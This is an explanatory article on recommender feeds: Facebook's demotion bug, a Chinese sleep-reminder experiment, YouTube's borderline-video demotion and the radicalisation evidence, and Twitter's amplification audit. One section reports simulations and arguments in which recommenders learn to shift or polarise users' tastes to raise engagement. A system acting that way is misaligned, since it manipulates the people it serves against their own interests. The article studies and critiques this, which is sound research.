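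Carpenter concluded from the episode that Facebook is "an uncontrollable beast". One bug is weak evidence for that, since engineers found and fixed it, and banks and airlines also have long-lived software faults. The fault does show a gap between noticing a problem and understanding it. Facebook's monitoring detected the surge in October, but the company took until March to explain it, even though the cause was in code that people had written and could read, not in what a trained model had learned. Tools for tracing a single result would presumably help in such a search. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists among the leaked documents an employee's post mourning the loss of an internal tool that had helped staff understand why a given post ranked where it did.

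Instagram had a shorter and much more visible failure in February 2025. Users in several countries found their Reels filled with violent and gory videos, even though some had chosen the strictest filter for sensitive material. Meta apologised within about a day and said it had fixed an error that caused the app to recommend videos it should not have, but it did not explain the error. Users noticed that failure and raised the alarm themselves. They cannot notice a failed demotion in the same way, because a post that should have been far down the feed looks like any other post at the top. When The Verge told Sahar Massachi, a former member of Facebook's civic integrity team, about the 2021 bug, he asked, "How would we even know?" The public learned of that bug almost three weeks after the repair, because somebody leaked the report.

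## A bedtime reminder that increased night-time use on a Chinese video app

In the spring of 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms instructed its feed algorithm to promote videos of celebrities telling people to go to sleep. The software carried out this instruction correctly, whereas Facebook's demotions failed because its software did not follow instructions. But the users the platform chose for the promotion spent more time on the app at night, the opposite of the stated aim, and were still doing so two months later.

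Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, attribute the increase to retraining. They argue that the recommender learned about people's tastes from their reactions to the videos, which made their feeds more absorbing. If they are right, a company can worsen a feed's effects by trying to improve them, because anything it shows users also produces training data. The increase in night-time use is well established, but this explanation is much less so.

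### One extra video

The platform, which the researchers do not name, has more than 400 million daily users. A typical user receives about 400 videos a day, watches about 120 of them for five seconds or more, and spends 1.8 hours in the app. For the campaign, 28 celebrities, including actors, singers, comedians and a pianist, recorded clips of under thirty seconds telling the viewer, as a friend would, that it was time for bed. The platform presented the campaign as social responsibility. Internally, it also wanted to learn how a change to the ranking affects users and the recommender.

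The change itself was one added number:

score = usual score + b

The platform added b only to the scores of reminder clips, and only for users in the treatment group between 1 and 5 a.m. It stopped adding b for a user once a reminder had appeared in their feed, so nobody received more than one boosted clip. A boosted clip still had to outscore other videos to appear. Users in the control group kept the ordinary ranking and could see a reminder if it scored high enough without b.

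The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022, with a random 10% of users in the treatment group. Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 people from each group who had been active on the first day, and followed them for eight more weeks. Before the campaign, the groups were nearly identical in age, gender, phone price and app use.

Reminders reached 18.5% of the treatment group and 2.3% of the control group. About two-thirds of the sample opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. at least once that week, far more than saw a reminder, so the boost must have been fairly weak. Among the third who didn't open the app during those hours, the boost had no effect on who saw a reminder or how long people spent in the app, which is a good sign that the software worked as designed.

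Over the campaign week, the treatment group's night use was 14.75% higher than the control group's and its total use was 2.18% higher. Time spent on live streams, which a separate system handles, did not change. The researchers also totaled each person's use by week, which gave slightly different figures.

| | Campaign week | Week 1 after | Week 4 after | Week 8 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night use | +13.8% | +6.9% | +5.0% | +3.6% |
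| Total use | +2.1% | +0.9% | +0.9% | no clear difference |

A 2% gain in total use is large for a feed. LinkedIn got a similar increase in time spent on its feed by replacing its entire ranking model.

### How reliable the numbers are

The headline figures come from 1.6 million daily records, eight for each person. Someone who stays up late on Monday will probably do so on Tuesday, so eight records from one person contain less information than single records from eight people. Luo and colleagues report standard errors (a measure of how far chance could move an estimate) that allow for uneven variation, but they mention no correction for repeated records. The figures suggest that they made none. Their standard error for night use is 0.0016, in units of one standard deviation, which is what comes out if all 1.6 million records are treated as independent:

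√(1/800,000 + 1/800,000) ≈ 0.0016

The true value could be up to √8 (about 2.8) times as large. The weekly analysis avoids this problem because it has only one record per person per week. Its standard errors imply a 95% range of roughly 12% to 16% for the rise in night use during the campaign, and roughly 2% to 5% in the eighth week afterwards. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the effect on night use. The later increases in total use are less certain because each is of borderline statistical significance.

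The reminder increased night use by an estimated 93% among the people whom the boost actually reached, a surprisingly large effect for a clip of under thirty seconds. The researchers calculated this by dividing the average rise across the treatment group by the 16.2-point difference in exposure. The figure is so high partly because it is relative to average night use in the whole sample, including the third who had none. Leaving them out lowers it to about 60%. The people reached were probably heavier night users still, since longer scrolling gave the boost more chances to work. If they normally used the app at night three times as much as the average person in the whole sample (an invented figure), their increase would be about 31%.

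The effect is still large in minutes. A rise of 2.18% on 1.8 hours is about 2.4 minutes a day across the treatment group. If the whole increase came from the people the boost reached, each of them spent about 15 minutes more in the app every day. Luo and colleagues describe the intervention as changing at most 0.25% of a user's recommendations, or one video in 400. That overstates the change, because 400 is the number of videos recommended in a single day and the boost stopped after one clip, so it changed about one video in 3,200 over the eight days.

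### How retraining could have caused it

Luo and colleagues start from a recommender that underestimates how much some users like celebrity videos. It shows those users few such videos, so they have little chance to reveal that they like them, and the estimate stays low. The researchers also assume that changing a recommendation policy takes effort, such as retraining or engineering work, so a small amount of new evidence doesn't change the policy. They call this the "inaction zone".

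In their model, the recommender combines its old estimate with what it learns from new behaviour:

new estimate = (1 − ω) × old estimate + ω × true liking

Here ω is between 0 and 1 and is higher when the new behaviour is more informative. The feed changes only if the new estimate differs from the old one by more than a threshold. As an invented example, suppose the old estimate is 0.2, the true liking is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.1. Ordinary scrolling, with ω at 0.1, moves the estimate by 0.04, which is too little to change the feed. If the campaign raises ω to 0.5, the estimate moves by 0.2, and the recommender doubles the weight it gives to celebrity material. The new estimate remains after the boost ends, so the user has a better-matched feed and watches more.

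Engineers call it exploration when a feed shows people something whose appeal is uncertain to learn from their response. Luo and colleagues therefore call the campaign "forced exploration". In this account, what the message says hardly matters. A clip telling people to stay awake would give the recommender much the same information as one telling them to sleep, provided the same celebrity appeared in both.

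The theory is coherent, but the example depends heavily on the invented value of 0.5. For the example to hold, a recommender that already records a person's response to hundreds of videos a day would have to learn a great deal from one more. The researchers could not check whether it did, because they did not see the recommender's internal estimates and the platform would not tell them the size of b. They had to infer the retraining from what later appeared in people's feeds.

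### The changes in the rest of the feed

If the recommender had updated its estimates of users' tastes, the mix of videos should still have been different after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues compared the groups across 38 categories. These are some of the results, with each change given relative to the category's usual share.

| Category | Usual share of feed | Campaign week | Following eight weeks |
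|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 3.92% | +3.85% | +3.89% |
| Anime and comics | 3.19% | +2.19% | +2.45% |
| Celebrity entertainment | 2.03% | +1.46% | +0.58% |
| Sports | 1.83% | +1.20% | +1.34% |
| Film and television | 9.63% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Music | 3.80% | −1.26% | −1.00% |
| Cars | 2.33% | −1.47% | −1.79% |
| Books | 1.26% | −2.42% | −2.41% |

It is odd that games gained far more than celebrity entertainment, and that music lost ground. But the researchers define a category's closeness to celebrity content by how often it appeared, before the campaign, in the feeds of people who already liked celebrity videos. Categories that were closer on that measure gained more, and the relationship was much too strong to be due to chance if the individual estimates are sound.

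They use this pattern to argue against explanations in which only the users changed. A persuasive message should lose its force, and novelty should mostly attract people to the reminders themselves. Neither would obviously bring more anime into the feed weeks later. Advertising is a harder rival to dismiss, since the clips may have acted as advertisements for celebrities and everything associated with them, and advertising can have lasting effects on related products. To test this, the researchers separated what the feed offered from what people did with it:

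videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos played

The last term rose in nearly all categories, with no clear connection to celebrity content (p = 0.23), whereas advertising should have raised it particularly for celebrity-related categories by making people keener on them. Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender also got better at choosing videos within each category. They acknowledge that the clips might instead have made people fonder of the app in general. They consider this unlikely because live-stream viewing did not increase and the dose was tiny, but the tiny dose is an equal problem for their own theory.

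The timing of the category changes also doesn't fit well with retraining as the cause. The boost reached different people on different nights, and the platform updates its models in batches, so a change caused by retraining ought to be small in the campaign week and larger afterwards. Games, anime, sports and books had already shifted by almost their full amount in the first week, and they stayed there for two months while the effect on night use shrank by three-quarters. A steady difference like this would also appear if the two groups had happened to have slightly different tastes from the start. The researchers compared the groups' ages and time in the app before the campaign, but they report no such comparison of their feeds. Repeated records are also a more serious problem here, because eight weeks of data has 56 daily records per person, which could make the standard errors up to seven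 times too small. There is no weekly analysis of categories to use instead.

Alternatively, late-night feeds may contain more games and anime than daytime feeds. Anyone who stayed up longer would then see more of both over the day, even if the recommender's estimates didn't change. Daily averages can't distinguish this explanation from retraining.

The increase in celebrity videos was also very small. Their share rose by 0.58% from 2.03%, so the average member of the treatment group saw about one extra celebrity video every three weeks. Even if the whole increase went to people the boost had reached, those people would have seen one more every three or four days.

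As further evidence, Luo and colleagues divided users into five groups by how many celebrity videos they had been shown before the campaign, and predicted that the recommender would learn most about those in the middle. The share of celebrity videos did rise most in the second and third groups, by 1.13% and 1.71%. But none of the differences between groups is statistically significant, even with standard errors that are probably too small. The theory could also have explained other results, since the users shown the fewest celebrity videos had the least chance to reveal that they liked them.

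### What the users may have done

Luo and colleagues argue against habit mainly on the grounds that it would repeat people's old viewing patterns, whereas the mix of categories changed. If the category figures are doubtful, habit becomes a serious possible explanation. Someone who stays to watch a favourite actor at 2 a.m. may go to bed later, wake later, and be on the app again at 2 a.m. the next night. Such an effect would be largest in the first week and then fade, as the effect on night use did.

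People may also have resented being told to go to bed. Psychologists call this reactance, a response to a perceived threat to one's freedom, and Luo and colleagues do not test it. Hu and Wang (2025), in *Addressing excessive social media use*, surveyed 242 users of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Douyin shows similar celebrity reminders, usually after an hour of continuous use. Most respondents were students. Those who found the reminders more intrusive felt a greater threat to their freedom, reacted with more anger and criticism, and were less inclined to comply. The survey relied on self-reports and had no group without reminders, so it can't show that the reminders increased anyone's viewing. Brief irritation is also unlikely to have caused two months of late nights.

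Reminders don't always backfire. Hu and Wang cite one experiment in which phone vibrations cut daily time on Facebook by more than 20%, and another in which screen-time notifications made no significant difference. In the Chinese data, among people who had not used the app at night in the week before the campaign, night use was about 2% lower in the treatment group. But night use among these people was very low anyway, and the difference could easily be chance.

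The platform could have tested the retraining theory by boosting the clips for two groups and excluding one group's reactions from the training data. If night use rose equally in both, retraining would not be the cause. It could also have tested the celebrity and the sleep message separately, by promoting a celebrity clip with no mention of sleep and a sleep reminder with no celebrity. Without such tests, the experiment doesn't establish that retraining was the main cause, though it plausibly contributed.

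### Other feeds that learned from a protective measure

There is better evidence that a protective measure can change a feed and that later viewing can undo the change. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, studied TikTok's "Not Interested" button with automated accounts that imitated users. Each account first watched every video it received on one topic (cooking, fitness or sports betting). The researchers then made copies of each account with identical viewing histories, so any later difference between their feeds had to come from how the copies behaved next. Some copies marked videos on the topic as "Not Interested" and others skipped them. Both methods reduced the topic's share of the feed, and the button usually worked better. When some of the copies began watching the topic again, it came to dominate many of their feeds again, though less often for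 sports betting.

The TikTok accounts reacted to every relevant video in runs of 200, whereas the Chinese users received one boosted clip. The results from Kaplan and colleagues therefore support the general idea that a feed adjusts quickly to what people watch, but they do not make it more plausible that a single clip had such a large effect.

A recommender can also apply what it learns from one user to others. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) formally describes the problem this creates for experiments: when both groups supply data to a shared model, that model differs from the one either group would have produced alone. Luo and colleagues accept that some of the change may have spread to their control group, which would make the measured effect too small. They expect this spillover to be small because the treatment group was only 10% of users and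 a person's recommendations depend mainly on that person's own history. This is reasonable, but it means that the recommender must have learned nearly everything from each user's response to one clip rather than from the pooled data.

Engineers at the games platform Roblox found that such tests can miss improvements that appear after launch. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) describes a new thumbnail design that had no significant effect in tests before either phase of its launch, but improved the company's main measures after both. Creators had probably adapted their pictures to the new format, and the recommender had probably gathered more data favouring the new design. Changes to the ranking formula also did better after launch than in tests.

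### What a one-week test would have caught

An ordinary A/B test would have revealed the main problem with the sleep reminders within a week, as long as somebody looked at night use. The worst effects of Facebook's 2018 change, by contrast, depended on how publishers and political parties responded once everyone had the new ranking. But a routine review at the Chinese platform would have counted the result as a success. The company earns its money from advertisements, virtual gifts and shopping, and its central business measure is total engagement, where a 2% increase is normally a reason to launch.

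Short tests usually get the direction of an effect right. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating for the Long Term* on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, most of whom considered reversals between short-term and long-term effects rare. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But changes that affect the quality of content are among the exceptions. When Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

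*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a study by Google researchers, found that regular A/B tests of exploration often show no gain in engagement, or even a loss, and miss the benefits that come later. The sleep reminders had their largest effect immediately, which is another reason to doubt that exploration explains the whole effect.

A one-week test would have greatly overstated the lasting effect, since the rise in night use was nearly four times as large in the campaign week as in the eighth week afterwards. Neither a one-week test nor a longer one of the same design could have separated retraining from habit. Nobody measured sleep, either. Time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. is a sensible substitute, but some of the extra viewing may have replaced time on another app rather than sleep.

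Apps are still adding similar reminders. On 23 October 2026 the Chinese short-drama app Hongguo began placing them among its recommended videos, the business news site 每经网 reported in *红果短剧上线防沉迷提醒视频* (2026). Characters from popular dramas look into the camera and tell viewers to put down their phones, after long viewing or late at night. The clips last 10 to 20 seconds, and Hongguo plans to let users choose when they appear, the technology site 钛媒体 reported in *红果短剧上线“休息提醒”与“睡眠提醒”机制*. Neither outlet mentions a test of whether the clips reduce viewing, or any plan to exclude viewers' reactions to them from the data used to train the feed.

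## YouTube's attempt to recommend less conspiracy and extremist video

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos promoting conspiracy theories and other harmful falsehoods. By December it reported that Americans were spending 70% less time watching such videos through its recommendations. This change apparently did what the company wanted, unlike the Chinese sleep reminders, which moved behaviour the wrong way. How much control it demonstrates depends on what the 70% measures and on whether YouTube's recommendations had been pushing people towards extreme views.

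### From clicks to satisfaction surveys

YouTube had changed its feed's goal before. At first it treated a click as a sign that a viewer wanted the video. In a 2021 post for YouTube, an engineer who had helped build the system for more than a decade explained why this failed, using the example of someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. That viewer might click on one promising title after another and find only fans talking about the match in their bedrooms, yet the system would count every click as a success. In 2012 the company added watch time to the goal, and it kept the change even though views immediately fell by 20%.

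Watch time was also a flawed measure, because people can spend time on videos they don't value. The engineer gave the example of his own late nights watching random videos. YouTube therefore began asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts watch time as "valued" only if the video earned four or five. Most people never answer, so a model predicts the ratings they would have given. Engineers keep some real answers out of the training data to check the model's predictions.

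The surveys provide some of the information about states of mind that Liu and Dean found missing from feeds. But YouTube can't use them to identify misinformation, because a viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. To recommend fewer such videos, YouTube needed a goal that could take priority over viewers' satisfaction.

### Raters, a classifier and demotion

The company chose to target "borderline" content, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules but don't. In its January 2019 announcement, YouTube gave examples: videos that promote phony miracle cures, say the Earth is flat or make blatantly false claims about the attacks of 11 September 2001. It said the change would affect less than 1% of the videos on the site. These videos would stay online, and they could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers.

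People outside the company rate a sample of videos, using published guidelines. They judge whether each video is inaccurate, deceptive, intolerant, or potentially harmful. Up to nine people assess each one, and doctors advise on medical claims. Engineers then train a classifier, a program that sorts videos into categories, to reproduce the raters' consensus. The classifier scores videos that nobody has rated, and YouTube lowers the ranking of those labeled borderline. YouTube began with a small set of videos in the United States. By March 2021, according to YouTube's guide to its recommendations, the company had extended the system to every country where it operates.

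YouTube created the "borderline" category and decided how its ranking would use the outside raters' ratings. Narayanan says engineers avoid editorial decisions of this kind. YouTube made them and then attributed them to the raters, when a spokesperson told Gizmodo that "we don't determine what is borderline".

The method's main weakness is that a classifier learns from old examples, while conspiracy theories keep changing. Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, acknowledged in February 2022 that the main classifier missed some new narratives (Tubefilter, 2022). The company was adding narrower classifiers, keywords in more languages and information from regional analysts.

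### What the 70% figure measures

YouTube published the figure in *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* in December 2019, after more than 30 changes to its recommendations. It covers only borderline videos that viewers in the United States reached through YouTube's recommendations, from channels they did not subscribe to. According to a footnote, the company compared average watch time from 17 September to 14 October with the level in January, when it first took action.

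A comparison of two periods can't separate the effect of the new ranking from other changes between them. Interest in a conspiracy theory rises and falls with the news. YouTube also announced new measures against hateful videos that June, and any videos it deleted could no longer be recommended, whatever the ranking. A holdout group still using the old ranking would have controlled for both, but the footnote doesn't mention one.

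YouTube also did not explain how it identified borderline videos for the count. If it used the same classifier that chose which videos to demote, the count would leave out any videos the classifier missed. Suppose people watch 100 hours of recommended borderline videos, and the classifier flags videos that account for 80 of those hours. If demotion cuts the 80 hours to 24, YouTube would report a fall of 70%. The other 20 hours would continue, so the true total would be 44 hours, a fall of 56%.

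The figure also leaves out borderline videos that people reached through subscriptions, searches or links from other sites. According to the engineer's post, those routes supplied most of the views by 2021. He said the company aimed to keep views of borderline videos through recommendations below 0.5% of all views. That target was not very demanding, since YouTube had said in 2019 that borderline videos made up a fraction of 1% of American viewing, however people found them.

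Outsiders can't check the 70% figure because they don't have the classifier's labels or the watch-time data behind it. Paul noted in *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow* that little public evidence supported the company's claims. Researchers also can't rerun the old system to see what it would have recommended. Demotion directly changes what the feed shows, and YouTube can measure watch time precisely, so a substantial fall is still likely, but its exact size is much less certain.

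The change was probably also easier for YouTube than reducing the weight of comments was for Facebook, because YouTube had little reason to fear that it would hurt its business. The engineer wrote that many borderline videos cannot carry advertisements, and that an earlier demotion of tabloid-style videos had raised total watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months.

### Why a feed might push people towards extremes

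The change followed years of complaints that YouTube radicalised its viewers. Tufekci made the best-known complaint in a 2018 New York Times essay, writing that the site seemed to "constantly up the stakes", so that videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this "rabbit hole", in which recommendations become increasingly extreme, from a "filter bubble", in which they merely resemble what the viewer has already watched.

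Tufekci's explanation was that extreme videos hold people's attention. Stuart Russell went further in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, writing that a system built to maximise clicks gets more of them by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict, and that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. The system would then benefit from making a moderate viewer extreme, even if that viewer didn't yet enjoy extreme videos. Russell wrote that this was already happening and that its consequences included the resurgence of fascism.

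This incentive depends on how far ahead the system optimises. Suppose a viewer clicks on 50% of moderate videos and 40% of partisan ones, but seeing one partisan video changes their tastes, so that they click on 80% of partisan videos afterwards. A system that maximises the chance of the next click always recommends a moderate video and averages 5 clicks from ten recommendations. A system that maximises clicks over all ten recommends only partisan videos and averages 0.4 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.6 clicks.

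Carroll, Russell and colleagues (2022) tested this on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represented each user's taste as an angle on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. They made users choose more predictably when their tastes were near 80 or 270 degrees, which let a recommender get more engagement from them there. They trained one recommender to maximise engagement with the next item and another to maximise engagement over a whole series of items. A third was also trained over a whole series, but its training goal gave credit for items that users would have liked before the system influenced them.

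The researchers then valued the items that users chose in three ways.

| Tastes used to value the items | Next item only | Long run | Long run with the added credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes they would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-run system got the most engagement, but it did so by changing what users liked, and the items it recommended had no value judged by their original tastes. The system that considered only the next item also changed users' tastes, though less. The modified goal largely prevented the shift, with some loss of engagement, so a company worried about this effect could reduce it.

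Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, found similar behaviour in a simulated political feed. A standard learning algorithm consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, then get more clicks with later ones that matched their new views. An algorithm can learn this without any concept of an opinion, as long as its early recommendations affect later clicks and its goal counts those clicks.

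Both simulations show that the incentive can exist, but not that it is strong on YouTube. Carroll and colleagues say they deliberately chose conditions in which manipulation would benefit the recommender. They also cite work by YouTube and Meta on training recommenders for long-run results, so real platforms could have such an incentive. But a real system can gain much more easily by finding videos people already like, and the effect of one recommendation on someone's politics is probably tiny compared with the ordinary randomness of their clicks. Russell's premise about predictability is also uncertain. YouTube says borderline videos are no more engaging than others on average, but average engagement doesn't measure how predictable their enthusiasts are.

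Designing a recommender to look only at the next click may not completely remove the incentive to change viewers. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe earlier work by Krueger and colleagues on systems that shift their users' opinions when developers train many versions and keep the most successful. Companies do something similar with A/B tests. If one version happens to change viewers so that they watch more by the second week, it can win a two-week test, even though it selects each video only to get the next click.

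### What people watched and what YouTube offered

Some early evidence of radicalisation came from comments. In a 2020 study summarised by Liu and colleagues, Ribeiro and colleagues examined more than 330,000 videos from 349 channels, mostly from before the 2019 change. People who had commented on milder right-wing channels were more likely to comment later on "alt-right" ones, which promote white nationalism. But researchers can't tell from comments whether people found those channels through recommendations or by looking for them.

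Browsing records suggest that many people who watched radical videos sought them out. A 2021 study by Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues followed Americans' desktop browsing from 2016 to 2019, so much of its data also predates the change. On average, people did not watch more radical videos as time passed or as a session went on. Those who watched them also visited similar material elsewhere, and often reached the videos through links on other sites. This is the best evidence against the idea that YouTube radicalised its typical user before the change. However, browsing records contain only what people opened, so the study doesn't show what YouTube offered them.

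A study by Chen and colleagues, using data from after the 2019 policy change, found that few people watched extremist channels and that those who did tended to subscribe to them already. The policy exempts recommendations to subscribers, so it has little effect on the most committed viewers.

In *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2026) compared people whose views became more extreme with people whose views did not. They surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later, asking, for example, whether they would support an organisation that sometimes broke the law for their beliefs. Only 52 of those who had become more extreme had watched enough YouTube to study. The language of the videos they watched scored 6.8% higher for anger and 13% higher for grievance than that of videos watched by a comparison group of 286. But their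 exposure to both fell over the year, which is hard to reconcile with a feed that kept getting more extreme. The statistical tests also drew thousands of repeated samples from the same few people's histories, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

Researchers study YouTube's recommendations through sock-puppet audits, in which automated accounts or browsers imitate users and record what YouTube recommends to them. Haroon and colleagues ran 100,000 such accounts after the change. They concluded that YouTube directed right-wing users to extreme material, but that recommendations became only slightly more extreme along a chain. Such audits do not compare these recommendations with what the same person would have watched without following them.

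Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used the viewing histories of 125 Americans from 2021 and 2022, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three chose videos by fixed rules. One always took the top suggestion beside the video, another picked at random from the top 30 there, and the last picked at random from 15 on the homepage.

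The accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had, and the gap was largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. The researchers' fitted formula gives an idea of its size. If someone's first 60 videos included 40 from far-right channels and 20 from centrist ones, the gap between that person and an account taking the top suggestion would be about

0.029 + 40 × 0.003 − 20 × 0.001 ≈ 0.13

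on a scale where anything above 0.16 counts as far right. Taking YouTube's suggestions would have removed most of the partisanship from such a person's viewing.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewers' preferences matter most and that recommendations, if anything, moderate them. This is convincing for someone who lets YouTube choose, but less so for real viewers, who choose for themselves. Suppose the homepage offers 14 moderate videos and one extreme one. An account clicking at random will pick the extreme video once in 15 tries on average, while an enthusiast may pick it every time. Under the audit's method, that difference would count as preference, even though YouTube supplied the video. The real histories also came from people who had used YouTube's recommendations for years, and the audit can't measure how much those recommendations had shaped their preferences.

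Another test measured how quickly YouTube adapts when a person's viewing changes. Accounts watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history, then switched to videos from a moderate viewer's history. After the switch, far-right suggestions beside the videos almost disappeared within about 30 to 40 videos. A few remained on the homepage after 90 videos, and they declined more slowly for accounts with the longer far-right history.

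The researchers limit their conclusions to the period after 2019. Most of the other evidence is also American, and an audit in one country may not predict what happens elsewhere, particularly where YouTube's classifiers have less material in the local language. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) used automated browsers on computers in Kyrgyzstan, set to Kyrgyz, to record homepage, search, autoplay and sidebar recommendations, but it concerns colonial content rather than extremism. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking* (2026) tests the possible influence of browsing on other websites, which earlier audits mostly left out. Its automated browsers, which are not logged in to any Google account, visit 20 political or misleading news articles and then return to YouTube to record whether the homepage has changed.

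### Whether slanted recommendations change opinions

Audits measure exposure, so even a perfect one would not show whether the videos change people's minds. Liu and colleagues tested this in four experiments between 2021 and 2024, recruiting 8,883 people. They built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, people watched an opening video and then chose the next from four recommendations. Three of the four took the same side as the video just watched for one group, while the other group saw an even split. People watched up to five videos, for about 23 minutes on average, and answered questions about the policy a week before watching and again immediately afterwards.

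The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. Compared with people of the same politics who got balanced recommendations, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the slant clearly shifted opinions in only two groups, both in the third experiment. Conservatives moved 0.03 to the right, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. The fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole idea with fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage. Sequences that became more extreme had no more effect than sequences that stayed the same.

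These experiments were run after YouTube's change, but they also offer some evidence about the old system, because the researchers made the recommendations more slanted than YouTube's own. A common and reasonable objection is that 23 minutes of watching may not show what years of it would do, though much shorter videos have changed opinions in other experiments. Another limitation is that the researchers, for ethical reasons, avoided white nationalism and vaccine scepticism, which are closer to what critics fear.

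Rare conversions would also barely change an average. If one viewer in 100 moved by half the length of the scale and nobody else moved at all, the average would change by 0.005. The first three experiments could reliably detect no change smaller than 0.02 to 0.04. One percent of YouTube's roughly 250 million American users would be 2.5 million people.

### What British neo-Nazis remember

Some people who became extremists say that YouTube's recommendations helped. *Red pill stories* (Karas, 2025) analyses 40 accounts by 34 activists of how they came to their beliefs. The accounts come from a search of 1,101 hours of livestreams and podcasts by Patriotic Alternative, one of Britain's largest fascist organisations. YouTube features in 27 of them. Many of the activists describe starting with mainstream conservative or libertarian videos and moving by stages to neo-Nazi ones. A man calling himself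 Horus said he had searched for "cultural Marxism", and autoplay then took him to a video on a British National Party channel that he would never have clicked on himself.

These accounts can't be used to estimate how often YouTube has this effect, because they all come from people who became neo-Nazis. Someone who turned off the same video would be unlikely to discuss it on a fascist podcast. The activists also know one another's stories and tell their own in a common pattern, in which an innocent person discovers a hidden truth. Still, Horus and others describe particular videos and the feature that played them, and it would be surprising if all of them were mistaken. Their accounts are compatible with the experiments, since a few conversions among millions of viewers would not show up in an average.

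Karas reports that activists now say YouTube no longer leads people to far-right videos as it did a few years ago. They have no reason to flatter the company, so this is modest independent evidence that YouTube changed what people see. But deleting channels may have contributed as much as demoting videos. Mark Collett, the group's founder, had more than 100,000 subscribers before YouTube banned him.

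### Which controls work for users

YouTube also gives viewers ways to correct their own recommendations. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested four of them in *Does This Button Work?* (2022), with 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension. When a volunteer rejected a video, the extension sent YouTube one of the four kinds of feedback or, for a comparison group, none. Mozilla then counted later recommendations that resembled the rejected video. Compared with no feedback, "Not interested" prevented only 11% of these recommendations, the dislike button 12%, removing the video from the watch history 29%, and "Don't recommend channel" 43%.

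YouTube replied that it does not intend these controls to block whole topics or viewpoints. That is a reasonable defence of the "Not interested" button, since someone might press it because of one bad video on a subject they like, but it doesn't help a person who wants to stop seeing the subject altogether. In tests by Kaplan and colleagues, TikTok's equivalent button reduced a whole topic's share of the feed.

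Changing the viewing history seems to work better than pressing buttons. When Hosseinmardi and colleagues cleared an account's history between experiments, they found no sign of the old topics in its new recommendations. In August 2023, YouTube stopped showing homepage recommendations to people who have turned off their watch history and have little earlier history. In the 2026 tracking audit, fresh browsers that were not logged in also received no homepage recommendations until they had played a video. Viewers can therefore start again, but they also lose the recommendations they liked.

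YouTube now publishes less about its control over borderline videos. In June 2026, its *Recommendations* page described promoting high-quality sources on news and medicine but did not mention borderline videos. YouTube's commitments still include reducing the spread of content that "brushes up against our policy lines", but they give no figure for how much of it people watch.

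## What Twitter's feed amplified, and the search for the reason

YouTube mentioned no holdout group when it published its 70% figure, but Twitter had kept one for years. When Twitter introduced a ranked home feed in 2016, it left a random 1% of its users on the chronological feed. In 2021 the company published a comparison of the two feeds. It found that its ranking had boosted right-wing parties more than left-wing ones in most of the countries it examined, but it did not know why.

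### Which parties gained

In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), Huszár, Ktena and colleagues compared this holdout group with a sample of 4% of users who had the ranked feed. Five of the six researchers had worked at Twitter, and the sixth was a paid consultant to the company. According to The Conversation, the groups had about 11.6 million and 46.5 million accounts respectively, far more than any outside study could recruit.

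The researchers counted a tweet as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. A party reached a user if that user saw at least one tweet by any of its politicians. They then calculated:

amplification = (share of ranked-feed users reached ÷ share of chronological-feed users reached) − 1

Suppose a party reaches 3% of the people with the chronological feed in a day and 6% of those with the ranked feed. Its amplification is 6 ÷ 3 − 1 = 1, or 100%. A party that reaches the same share of both groups scores 0%.

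The audit covered 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries from April to August 2020. In each country, Huszár and colleagues compared the largest mainstream left-wing party with the largest mainstream right-wing party. The right was amplified more in six countries, and in Germany the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The gap was widest in Canada (43% for the Liberals, 167% for the Conservatives) and Britain (112% for Labour, 176% for the Conservatives). If both Canadian parties had reached 3% of people through the chronological feed, the ranked feed would have taken the Liberals to 4.3% and the Conservatives to 8%. Leaving out senior members of the government made little difference, and being in power brought no consistent advantage.

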